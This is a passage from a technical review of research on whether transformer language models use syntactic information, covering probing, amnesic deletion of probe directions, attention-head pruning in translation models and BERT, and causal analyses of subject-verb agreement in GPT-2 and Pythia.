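Agarwal and colleagues then analysed 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", gave a significant result, and for only two of the three syntactic probes. They distrust this result because the non-syntactic control significantly predicted a different phenomenon, irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken". For subject-verb agreement, all three syntactic probes had slightly negative slopes, but none was significant.

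In their most detailed comparison, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the one link that the minimal-pair test depends on, using four difficult sets of sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this is the link between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, the probe and the minimal-pair test both succeeded or both failed on only 40–60% of sentences for most models. Two unrelated tests that each succeed 70% of the time would agree on 58% by chance. Agarwal and colleagues also compared whole-tree scores between the sentences each model got right and those it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had five or more models with significantly better trees for the sentences they got right.

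This is good evidence against using a probe score as a stand-in for grammatical ability. But Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing doesn't predict performance "at all" is a little too strong. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. A moderate relationship is still possible, particularly as the sample mixes designs and contains several sizes of the same model. The comparison also can't show that any one model doesn't use its syntactic information. Two models might both depend on that information but store it in different forms, which a linear probe could recover more accurately from one than from the other.

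### Erasing what the probe reads

A more direct test is to delete the information from a single model and see whether its predictions suffer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as the label of the link between a word and its parent, and then removed the directions in the vector space that the probe used. For a direction w of length 1, the operation is

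h′ = h − (h · w)w

This sets the vector's component along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A new probe may still find the same property in other directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until new probes did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting vectors to BERT's final step, which predicts the word.

Deleting a large part of any vector is likely to do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on text without placeholders, where accuracy starts high because BERT can see the word it has to predict.

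| Property | Directions removed | Before | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Beginnings of phrases | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but their figures hardly support this. To erase that information, they removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves almost nothing. When BERT had to fill placeholders, as in training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7%, and removing random dimensions caused the same drop. By their own rule, when random removal does similar damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. They also gave the dependency labels back and retrained the final step, but accuracy on text without placeholders recovered only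 to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other useful information too. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger.

The result for phrases shows why a probe's ability to find information in a model is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

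*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original deletion method with two newer methods that remove a property more precisely. With the original method, random deletion had a larger effect than targeted deletion in two of three cases. This never happened with the newer methods.

Another problem is that many experiments delete only one direction, although the model may store the same information in others. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with a vector that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy and the experimenter deletes it, the second remains. The deletion will not affect a model that uses the second copy, even though that model needs y, but a model that uses the first will fail even though y is still available. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as counting open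 brackets, deleted the probe's direction and trained new probes, which recovered nearly all of the original accuracy. In two pretrained models, some information that had looked unused was essential. Repeated deletion, continued until linear probes could no longer read the value, reduced the models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

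### Brackets and a small test of agreement

Strings of nested brackets are a convenient test case because their structure is known exactly. In "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, however far back it is. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on such strings. Their probes partly recovered how deeply each bracket was nested (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the tree (0.35). The second layer's head put about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket.

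Removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions didn't either, whereas removing two random directions reduced it by 20 points. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. In these models, the attention pattern was a much better guide than the probes to what mattered for accuracy.

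The paper's claim that the models don't use depth and distance is less secure. Sharma and colleagues don't report retraining the probes after the deletion, so Jiang's objection applies. When they also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They accept that the head probably uses this information to find the bracket. The apparent conflict may arise because their probes read the vectors after the last layer, where a deletion would come too late to affect the head.

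In a pilot experiment, Sharma and colleagues applied the same design to subject-verb agreement. They built sentences from a template with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns were randomly singular or plural, and a final marker where the model had to choose the verb's number. Four models, trained from different random starting points, all got more than 99% right, however many phrases intervened. In three of them, blocking attention from the marker to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth retrieved some of the information in the first layer and failed only when this attention was blocked in both layers.

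These small models therefore need an attention link between verb and subject at test time. But the template removes every other clue to the verb's number, and with one head per layer the models have few alternative routes. BERT has far more heads and ordinary text offers more clues, so blocking one link in BERT could easily have no effect. The pilot also falls short of its stated aim of separating information that probes can read from information the models use. Its probes read the subject's number almost perfectly, but Sharma and colleagues report no test of deleting that information.

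### How much of the research only observes

Graichen and colleagues reviewed work up to July 2025 and classified 81% of it as purely observational. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. This figure relies on the studies' own accounts, and Graichen and colleagues note that researchers publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

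The success rate of probes is also similar for all types of grammatical phenomena, even though models handle some types better than others. On BLiMP, the median accuracy is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for quantifiers and for the limits on forming questions.

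## What did the pruning studies find?

Transformers from around 2019 could lose most of their attention heads and still translate or classify text almost as well as before. In the best-known pruning experiment, by Voita and colleagues, heads that track syntax were among the last to be pruned. The experiment measured translation quality, not grammar, and let the network adapt while heads were being removed, so it supports a weaker claim than the common paraphrase that removing syntactic heads hurts a model most.

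### A gate on every head

Voita and colleagues first estimated the importance of each of the 48 encoder heads without removing any. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the model's top choice for the next output word and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons that produced it. If two neurons add 3 and 1 to a sum, they get 75% and 25% of its relevance. A head's importance is the total relevance of its neurons as a share of the total for all heads in its layer.

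In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. Many of these were positional heads, which attend most strongly to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the previous or next token. Others were syntactic heads. The most important head in the first layer attended to rare words. In the subtitles model, it attended most strongly to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

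The remaining heads might still have been doing something useful that was harder to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a single number g. In the notation of the first section, a layer with eight heads then changes the running vector x into

x + g₁W₁r₁ + g₂W₂r₂ + … + g₈W₈r₈

A gate of 1 leaves its head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it for every input, because the gate's value doesn't depend on the sentence.

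Training would normally leave all the gates open, because the loss includes no penalty for using more heads. Adding a penalty on the L₀ norm, the number of nonzero gates, would favour using fewer, but gradient descent can't minimise this number directly. Moving a gate from 0.8 to 0.3 leaves the count unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is zero and doesn't push the gate towards closing.

Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random during training and penalised the probability that it was open, which does change smoothly. The gates follow a Hard Concrete distribution, which earlier work had used to prune individual weights. The procedure draws a number s between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution, stretches the range slightly at both ends, and cuts off whatever falls outside:

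g = s(1 + 2ε) − ε, then set to 0 if negative and to 1 if above 1

With ε = 0.1, for example, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and closes the gate completely. A draw of 0.97 becomes 1.064 and opens it fully, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Each head has its own parameters φ, which training can adjust to make a closed gate more or less likely. The full objective is

L(θ, φ) = translation loss + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0 | φᵢ))

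where θ stands for the model's ordinary weights. The sum is the expected number of open gates, so λ acts as a price per head. Roughly speaking, a head survives if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than λ after the rest of the network has adjusted. In practice almost every gate ended up nearly always open or nearly always closed, so Voita and colleagues could set each one to 0 or 1 for testing.

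They started from a fully trained model, added the gates and continued training. In the main experiment they gated only the encoder's heads and froze the decoder, the part that generates the Russian sentence. Freezing the decoder prevented it from taking over the functions of pruned encoder heads, but the encoder's remaining heads and feed-forward layers could still change.

### What was left after pruning

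The measure of success was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match a human reference. On the WMT data, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On subtitles, it lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 encoder heads. With 4 heads across six layers, at least two encoder layers had no attention left and could only transform each position separately.

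Voita and colleagues then found that the subtitles model's encoder, pruned to 17 heads, still had at least one head for every function they had identified: attention to neighbouring words, to rare words, and along the various dependency relations. Limisiewicz and Mareček put the share of syntactic heads in these encoders at 15–19%, or about 7 to 9 of the 48, so pruning could have removed every head for some of these functions.

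How surprising the functions' survival is depends on how many heads originally shared each one. If someone kept 17 of 48 heads at random, a function with one head would survive 35% of the time, and a function with two heads 59% of the time. Six functions with two heads each would all survive in about 3% of random selections. Some functions probably had more than two heads, which would make their survival less surprising, and Voita and colleagues don't report a comparison with random selection. Still, the gates seem to have preferentially kept heads with recognisable functions.

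As heads were pruned, some of the remaining ones took on several functions. For example, some positional heads began to track dependency relations as well. The analysis labelled heads by what they did after pruning, so a syntactic head in the smallest models may have been an ordinary positional head in the full one. The encoder kept some way of attending along dependency links, but it didn't always keep the heads that had originally done so.

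This drift is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that such attention is useful for translation. If tracking subjects and objects were only a by-product, other heads would be unlikely to take it over as the encoder is pruned. But a head that attends to neighbouring words already matches many dependency links, and a small shift in its attention could take it past the 10% margin that Voita and colleagues use to define a syntactic head. They don't give accuracies for the heads that changed, so it is hard to tell how much better those heads became at tracking syntax.

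In a further experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 of the model's attention heads, including those the decoder uses to attend to earlier Russian words and to the encoder. Pruning removed heads most readily from the encoder, which also contained the syntactic heads. It tended to keep the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder, without which the model couldn't translate at all.

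### Kept longest is not the same as hurting most

Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned, "confirming their importance directly". The evidence is less direct than that, because they never removed the syntactic heads while keeping the others. The order in which heads disappear under a rising penalty can differ a great deal from their ranking by the damage each would cause if removed from the full model.

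Suppose heads A and B both signal whether the subject is plural, and head C does something unrelated. Removing A or B alone doesn't raise the loss, removing C raises it by 0.1, and removing both A and B raises it by 0.5. If pruning minimizes the loss plus a penalty of 0.2 for each head kept, it removes C and either A or B, say A. Only B is left, even though removing it from the full model would not have raised the loss. Pruning has removed C, even though C is the only head whose removal raises the loss by itself.

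Conversely, the gates would close a vital head early if the encoder could easily replace it during further training, so pruning measures what is hard for a network to rebuild.

The different numbers of heads also come from separate training runs with different values of λ, not from one model losing its heads one after another. "Last to be pruned" therefore means that syntactic functions were still present in the runs with the highest penalties.

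Even if translation suffered without syntactic encoder heads, that would not settle whether agreement depends on them. The encoder processes English, but the agreement in question is in the Russian output. When the decoder produces a verb, it can often take the number from the Russian subject it has just produced. Voita and colleagues describe the decoder's self-attention as working mainly like a language model for Russian. An encoder head that links English subjects to their verbs might help the decoder choose the right subject without being needed for the verb's ending.

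### How many wrong verbs fit into 0.15 BLEU?

BLEU counts how many words of the translation, and how many runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is too short:

BLEU = 100 · (length penalty) · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on, each computed over the whole test set. A verb with the wrong ending counts as a different word, so no run that includes it matches, but a model makes few such errors compared with the number of runs in a test set.

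An invented test set has 3,000 sentences of 24 words each, the average length in tokens of Voita and colleagues' WMT sentences. Each sentence contains 24 single words, 23 pairs, 22 runs of three and 21 runs of four, or 90 sequences in total. A verb in the middle of a sentence belongs to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 of these sequences. Many of those 10 wouldn't have matched the reference anyway, because a good translation often uses different words.

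Suppose that 150 verbs are wrongly inflected, one in every 20 sentences, and that runs containing verbs match as often as other runs do.

| Run length | Runs in test set | Matches before | Matches lost | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,000 | 43,200 | 90 | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 69,000 | 24,840 | 108 | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 66,000 | 15,840 | 108 | 24.0% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 63,000 | 9,450 | 90 | 15.0% | 14.9% |

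With no length penalty, BLEU falls from 29.7 to 29.5. Before rounding, the loss is 0.17, close to the 0.15 that Voita and colleagues report for pruning 38 heads. Ten wrong verbs would lower BLEU by about 0.01. In the worst case, where every run of words around the 150 verbs had matched before the error, the loss would be about 0.8.

A serious loss of syntactic ability could reduce BLEU by this little. Suppose the test set has two verbs per sentence, or 6,000 in total, and a pruned model makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. If this produces the wrong form for 2% of verbs, the model makes 120 new errors and loses about 0.14 BLEU. Yet it would fail nearly every sentence designed to test agreement across an attractor.

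The pruned models may have made no such errors, and the missing 0.15 BLEU may have come from poorer word choice. The score can't distinguish agreement errors from poorer word choice. On subtitles, which average 8 tokens per sentence, BLEU is somewhat more sensitive to agreement errors, because a verb in the middle of the sentence belongs to 10 of only 26 runs.

### Training with few heads from the start

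Voita and colleagues also trained new models from random weights, with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The pruned models did better in every case.

| Heads kept, of 144 | Data | Pruned after training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | WMT | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | WMT | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | WMT | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | WMT | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | WMT | 28.90 | 28.41 |
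| 144 | Subtitles | – | 32.4 |
| 104 | Subtitles | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| 61 | Subtitles | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| 28 | Subtitles | 32.27 | 31.84 |

They suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. This is plausible, but they don't report what the heads in the new models did. The pruned models may also have benefited from more training, since they started from a model that had already converged. Whatever the cause, the fact that a network works with 26 heads after training is poor evidence of how many it needs in order to learn.

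Other translation experiments support the same conclusion. Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, found that removing heads before training lowers quality. When they pruned during early training instead, they could remove up to three-quarters of the heads with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU in Turkish-to-English translation.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured the effect of removing heads at different stages of training in a small German-to-English translation model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the BLEU score fell in proportion to the number of heads they removed, so all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score. The division into important and unimportant heads therefore develops during training, though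 none of these experiments shows whether syntactic heads play a special part in it.

### Removing heads without further training

Michel and colleagues' main experiments avoid the problem of adaptation. They used ablation on finished models, although they call part of it pruning.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) tested the removal of attention heads from an English-to-French translation model and from BERT. The translation model had 96 encoder heads and a starting BLEU score of 36.05. Removing a single encoder head changed BLEU significantly in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the translations improved. The most harmful removal lowered BLEU by 0.53. The study also reduced whole layers to their best head, one layer at a time. In BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, this made no significant difference in any layer. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced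 with little loss, but reducing the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered BLEU by 13.56.

To remove heads from many layers together, Michel and colleagues needed an order of removal. Trying out every combination was impossible, so they ranked heads by how sensitive the loss is to each one. With g again standing for a head's gate, the score is

I = average over texts of | ∂L/∂g |, measured at g = 1

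The derivative estimates how much turning the head down a little would change the loss L. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all heads, so the method is no slower than a step of training. Taking the absolute value prevents texts on which the head helps from cancelling out texts on which it does harm, so the score measures how much influence a head has, whether good or bad.

They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT this way with no noticeable loss in performance, but removing more caused a sharp drop. This ranking also worked better than ranking heads by how much performance fell when each was removed alone, which fits the earlier example of heads A, B and C.

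The importance score has a weakness for studying grammar: it is averaged over ordinary text, so heads that matter only in difficult sentences get low scores. A head that changes the loss by 1.0 in 1% of texts and has no effect in the rest scores 0.01. A head that changes the loss by 0.05 in every text scores 0.05, so the method would remove the first head before the second.

The score can also be far too low when the model gives the correct word a very high probability. Suppose one head is solely responsible for making "are" about 400 times as probable as "is", a log ratio of 6, and that only these two verbs are possible. The loss for the correct verb is then log(1 + e^(−6g)). At g = 1 its slope is only about 0.015, because "are" already has nearly all the probability and turning the head down slightly changes little. Removing the head would raise the loss from 0.002 to 0.69, the value when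 both verbs are equally likely, so the score would understate the damage by a factor of nearly 50.

In their one direct test of grammar, Michel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) and found that they could remove about half of its heads before its judgments of grammaticality got noticeably worse. They didn't examine which heads they had removed. The 72 that remained could easily have included at least one for every major dependency relation, so the result limits how many heads the task needs but doesn't show what kind it needs. They also mention earlier work in which multi-head attention helped with subject-verb agreement, but they didn't test agreement in their pruned models.

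### Choosing the heads at random

If heads with recognisable functions are especially valuable, pruning heads at random should hurt a model clearly more than pruning that spares those heads. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed random heads from translation models and from BERT, then trained the translation models for 30 more epochs and BERT for 10. They averaged each result over three random selections.

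The English-to-Russian and English-to-German translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU when 60% of their 144 heads were removed. BERT lost less than 1% accuracy on average with half its heads removed. The English-to-Russian model improved by 0.50 BLEU with a quarter of its heads removed, perhaps because of the extra training. A gain of this size could easily hide a few hundred wrong verbs.

Budhraja and colleagues also tested claims about where the important heads are. Following Voita and colleagues, they kept more heads in the supposedly important layers of the translation model, then pruned those layers most heavily instead. Keeping more heads in those layers gave the better score in three of five comparisons, always by a small margin. They conclude that interpretation of attention heads "does not strongly inform pruning".

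This conclusion is broader than the experiment, which tested the location of heads and not their function. Random pruning also leaves many syntactic heads in place. When 60% of heads are removed, at least one head survives about 64% of the time for a relation tracked by two heads, and about 78% of the time for a relation tracked by three. If none survives, the model has 30 epochs of training in which to learn a new one.

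The random results also look worse when few heads remain. Budhraja and colleagues tested the same total numbers of heads that Voita and colleagues had reached by using gates on the whole model. Both groups trained English-to-Russian models of the same size on 2.5 million sentence pairs. The table shows the change in BLEU from each group's own full model. The random column gives the range over three ways of dividing the heads between the encoder, the decoder and the connection between them.

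| Heads kept, of 144 | Learned gates | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 to +0.04 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.61 to −0.31 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.14 to −1.05 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −2.14 to −1.26 |

With half the heads left, which heads remain makes almost no difference. With 26 left, random selection reduces performance about two or three times as much as learned selection. The two groups trained and tested their models somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the link between a head's importance and whether it can be pruned is weak partly because moderate pruning leaves enough good heads by chance. It doesn't show that the chosen heads are better because of syntax, since the gates also determined how many heads remained in each layer, and the weights adjusted gradually as heads closed.

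In BERT, the location of the removed heads did seem to matter. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all the heads from a block of middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of layers split between the top and bottom. This fits with Graichen and colleagues' finding that probing studies most often locate syntactic information in the middle layers. But pruning the middle layers leaves one long gap, while pruning the top and bottom leaves two shorter ones. Budhraja and colleagues found separately that pruning every other layer tends to do less damage than pruning neighbouring ones, so the length of the gap may explain much of the difference. Their tasks also provide little evidence about grammar, and they left out CoLA because its results tend to be noisy.

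### BERT's best and worst parts

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) does include CoLA. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that could match its performance if trained alone. Prasanna and colleagues looked for such subnetworks in BERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language understanding tests.

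Prasanna and colleagues extended Michel and colleagues' importance score to feed-forward layers. At each step they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring feed-forward layer, stopping before performance fell below 90% of the full model's. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they built two others of the same size, a random one and a "bad" one made mainly from the removed parts. Then they reset each subnetwork to its original pretrained weights and trained it on the task again.

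On most tasks the random subnetworks did about as well as the good ones, and even the bad ones learned a fair amount. The good subnetworks varied between runs that differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier. Agreement between runs about which heads survived, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a task depended on a fixed set of syntactic heads, the same heads should survive nearly every time.

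Prasanna and colleagues then took the parts that survived in all five runs, which they call super-survivors. These subnetworks contain 10% to 30% of the model. On six of the nine tasks, random and bad subnetworks of this size still did nearly as well after retraining. CoLA was an exception. Its scores are Matthews correlations, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgments, and the full model scores 0.56.

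| Subnetwork on CoLA | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, good | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Larger, random | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Larger, bad | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Small, super-survivors | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Small, random | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Small, bad | 0.01 | 0.13 |

When pruning leaves a larger subnetwork of BERT, it hardly matters which parts remain. In a small subnetwork, the right parts recover most of the ability to judge grammaticality, while other parts of the same size recover very little. The claim that all "tickets" (subnetworks) win is therefore weakest for the task closest to grammar.

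The CoLA results don't show that the super-survivors contain BERT's syntactic heads, because the same pattern appears on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The super-survivors score 0.80 there after retraining, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the random and bad subnetworks. CoLA and STS-B both have fairly small training sets, of about 10,000 and 7,000 examples, so a poor subnetwork may have too little data to recover. On MNLI, with 393,000 examples, all three small subnetworks end up between 0.75 and 0.77. Prasanna and colleagues also chose the good parts using the same sentences they scored them on, which gives those parts some advantage.

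Prasanna and colleagues removed heads and feed-forward layers together, so the CoLA result can't be attributed to attention alone. Whether BERT needs a particular head also depends on how much of the rest of the network is still there. When they pruned only heads, BERT stayed above the 90% limit with about 22% of them, but it had to keep about 49% when they pruned feed-forward layers as well.

They checked only crudely whether the surviving heads looked linguistic. They trained an image classifier to sort pictures of attention weights into types, such as attention to neighbouring words or to special markers. They took the number of heads with irregular patterns, which fit none of the other types, as an upper limit on how many might track something linguistic. Being a super-survivor had almost no correlation with having an irregular pattern (0.015, or 0.025 after accounting for the size of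 the vectors that each head moves).

This counts against the idea that pruning selects for linguistic heads in general, but it doesn't test syntactic heads as defined here. Prasanna and colleagues didn't compare any head's attention with a treebank, and irregular attention may have nothing to do with dependencies. Many of the important heads attended to the previous or next word, a pattern that Prasanna and colleagues consider redundant. Voita and colleagues also found that positional heads survived pruning, so both studies suggest that attending to neighbouring words is among the most useful things a head can do.

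### The missing comparison

None of these studies removes the syntactic heads together from one copy of a model, removes the same number of other heads from a second copy, and tests both on minimal pairs. A non-exhaustive search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no pruning study that does this with BLiMP or an agreement test. The gap is not very surprising, since only 29 of the 337 studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used BLiMP. Their review also excluded encoder-decoder models, so it doesn't cover the translation experiments that made head pruning well known.

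The other heads in such an experiment should come from the same layers as the syntactic ones, since Budhraja and colleagues' results suggest that it matters where heads are removed. Some should be positional heads, to separate the effect of losing syntactic attention from the effect of losing attention to neighbouring words. The experiment would also need more than one random set. If the syntactic heads were no more important than the others, removing them would do more damage than removing any of 19 random sets only 1 time in 20. Testing the models before and after further training would show whether they could recover the lost ability.

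Research on other abilities shows that selected heads can be compared with random ones in larger models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five heads selected for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, reduced its performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6%. Switching off five random heads reduced it by 6.0%. On simple arithmetic, performance dropped by 60.2% with the selected heads off and did not drop with the random ones off. The model was not retrained after the heads were switched off, but the study includes a comparison with random heads, which the pruning studies of syntax lack.

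Aoyama and Wilcox compared syntactic heads with others in small Pythia models by removing one head at a time. They wanted to know why language models become worse at predicting human reading as training continues, so they measured fit to reading data instead of grammatical accuracy. They could not attribute the decline to specific heads. Yao and colleagues measured grammatical agreement after ablating single heads. They did not train the model further after ablation, so their results concern what a finished model relies on.

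The recent study closest to a BLiMP test changes the strength of heads without removing them. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to look for heads that handle filler-gap dependencies. In these dependencies, a word such as "who" belongs to an empty position later in the sentence, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". Three heads in the middle layers stood out across seven types of construction.

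Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of these three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor on most filler-gap sets with room for improvement. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in sets where a prepositional phrase or relative clause containing a distracting noun separates the subject from the verb. Accuracy rose noticeably in other parts of BLiMP too, including quantifiers, the limits on forming questions, and binding, which concerns the nouns that words such as "herself" can refer to. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the three heads may track hierarchical structure in general, not just filler-gap dependencies.

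The gains in agreement came in the kind of sentence that has little effect on BLEU and other averages over ordinary text. But Kumon and Yanaka didn't compare the three heads with a treebank, so it is unclear whether they are syntactic heads in the usual sense. They also didn't report the same test with three random heads, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to these three. And they reduced the heads only to 80% strength, which is far from removing them.

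## Which heads does a trained model rely on for agreement, and do they stay the same?

Researchers have traced agreement most closely in Pythia-1b, where replacing one attention head's output with its average removes about two-thirds of the preference for the right verb. A different head mattered most when the model first learned agreement. Results from other models are less clear. Researchers have rarely checked whether the heads that matter for agreement also match dependency links.

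### Swapping the subject's number

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied agreement in GPT-2 by switching the subject between singular and plural. They start from the ratio

y = p(wrong verb) / p(right verb)

and measure how far it moves when "keys" becomes "key", while still counting "are" as the right verb:

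total effect = (y after the swap) / (y before the swap) − 1

Suppose "are" is 30 times as probable as "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" is 30 times as probable as "are" after "The key to the cabinet". The swap then raises y from 1/30 to 30, a total effect of 899. In five sizes of GPT-2, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came directly after the subject. It was lower when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated them but, surprisingly, higher when one or two adverbs separated them.

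The indirect effect measures how much of this change a single component can produce. The model reads the original sentence, but the experimenter sets one component to the value it would have had with the other subject, a form of activation patching. The formula is otherwise the same. If only one component passed on the subject's number, its indirect effect would equal the total effect.

The effects of individual neurons grew steadily towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. The transformer's design may explain part of this. If the verb comes right after a subject such as "keys", the model predicts it at the position of "keys", where the subject's number is already available. If other words intervene, some attention head has to carry the number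 forward to a later position.

Yet Finlayson and colleagues found no head that GPT-2 Small clearly relies on for agreement. This is the only model size for which they present results for heads. About as many heads had negative effects as positive ones, and for most sentence types the effects summed to roughly zero. The researchers suggest that these effects may be noise.

A sum near zero is weak evidence of noise, because heads that favour the right verb and heads that oppose it would also cancel out. One head in layer 10 had a negative effect in most sentence types where other words separate the subject from the verb, which looks more systematic than noise. The measure is also asymmetric, since a swap that doubles y scores +1 while a swap that halves it scores only −0.5.

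The paper also leaves unclear whether the swap replaced a head's attention weights or its output. A head that always attends to the subject may have nearly the same weights for "keys" and "key", since only the information it copies differs. Swapping the weights would then change almost nothing, even if the model relied entirely on that head.

Finlayson and colleagues next set each head to zero, which avoids this ambiguity but has its own drawbacks. The results were more consistent across sentence types. A head in the lowest layer stood out every time, but it always attended to the second word of the sentence. Another influential head, in layer 2, always attended to the fifth. In "The mother behind the cars", the second word is the subject and the fifth is the attractor, so a head that attends to a fixed position can look like one that finds nouns when the sentences are built from templates.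 Heads in the top layers also helped with agreement in most sentence types, but no single one stood out.

### Two more searches in GPT-2 Small

Later work on the same model points to different layers. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, patched each of the model's 144 heads and found the largest effect in layer 11, the last one. On the simplest sentences, a circuit (a small part of the network that performs a particular task) with 12 heads chose the right verb 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model.

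This is weak evidence, because guessing would score 50% and neither the circuit nor the full model does much better. For plural subjects, the circuit grew to 23 heads and still scored only 53%, compared with 88% for the full model. The simplest prompts also end in the subject, as in "Alice", where the model must choose between "walks" and "walk". No head has to retrieve the subject's number from an earlier word, so these prompts don't test the task that requires attention.

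In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used sentences with a noun between subject and verb. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask that switches columns of the weight matrices on or off in one attention or feed-forward block. They trained it to make the block's output similar for all singular subjects and clearly different for plural ones. The columns that stay on form the proposed circuit.

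They then switched off only that circuit and compared the model's scores for "is" and "are". Switching off the circuit in the attention block of layer 6 substantially reduced accuracy on new sentences with one intervening noun and on sentences with two. Switching off five random sets of the same size from the rest of the block did not reduce accuracy.

In GPT-2 Medium, however, Lepori and colleagues failed to find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, though they found one for reflexive pronouns. Their method also chooses weights by the attention block's output, which doesn't show where its heads attend. The chosen columns of weights may belong to several heads, none of which has to track a dependency relation.

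### One head in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model that depends on a particular head. Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 in all. They tested each head at the last word before the verb, using sentence beginnings such as "The guard near the doctors". Write G for their agreement gap, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. Necessity is the share of G that disappears when the head's average output replaces its normal one. The formula for sufficiency is

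sufficiency = (G − G with the patched output) / (G − G for the other subject)

The patched output is what the head produces when the subject has the other number. The last term is the gap when the model reads the sentence with the other subject, without patching. This gap is negative if the model handles agreement correctly, because G is still computed with the original subject's verb as the correct one.

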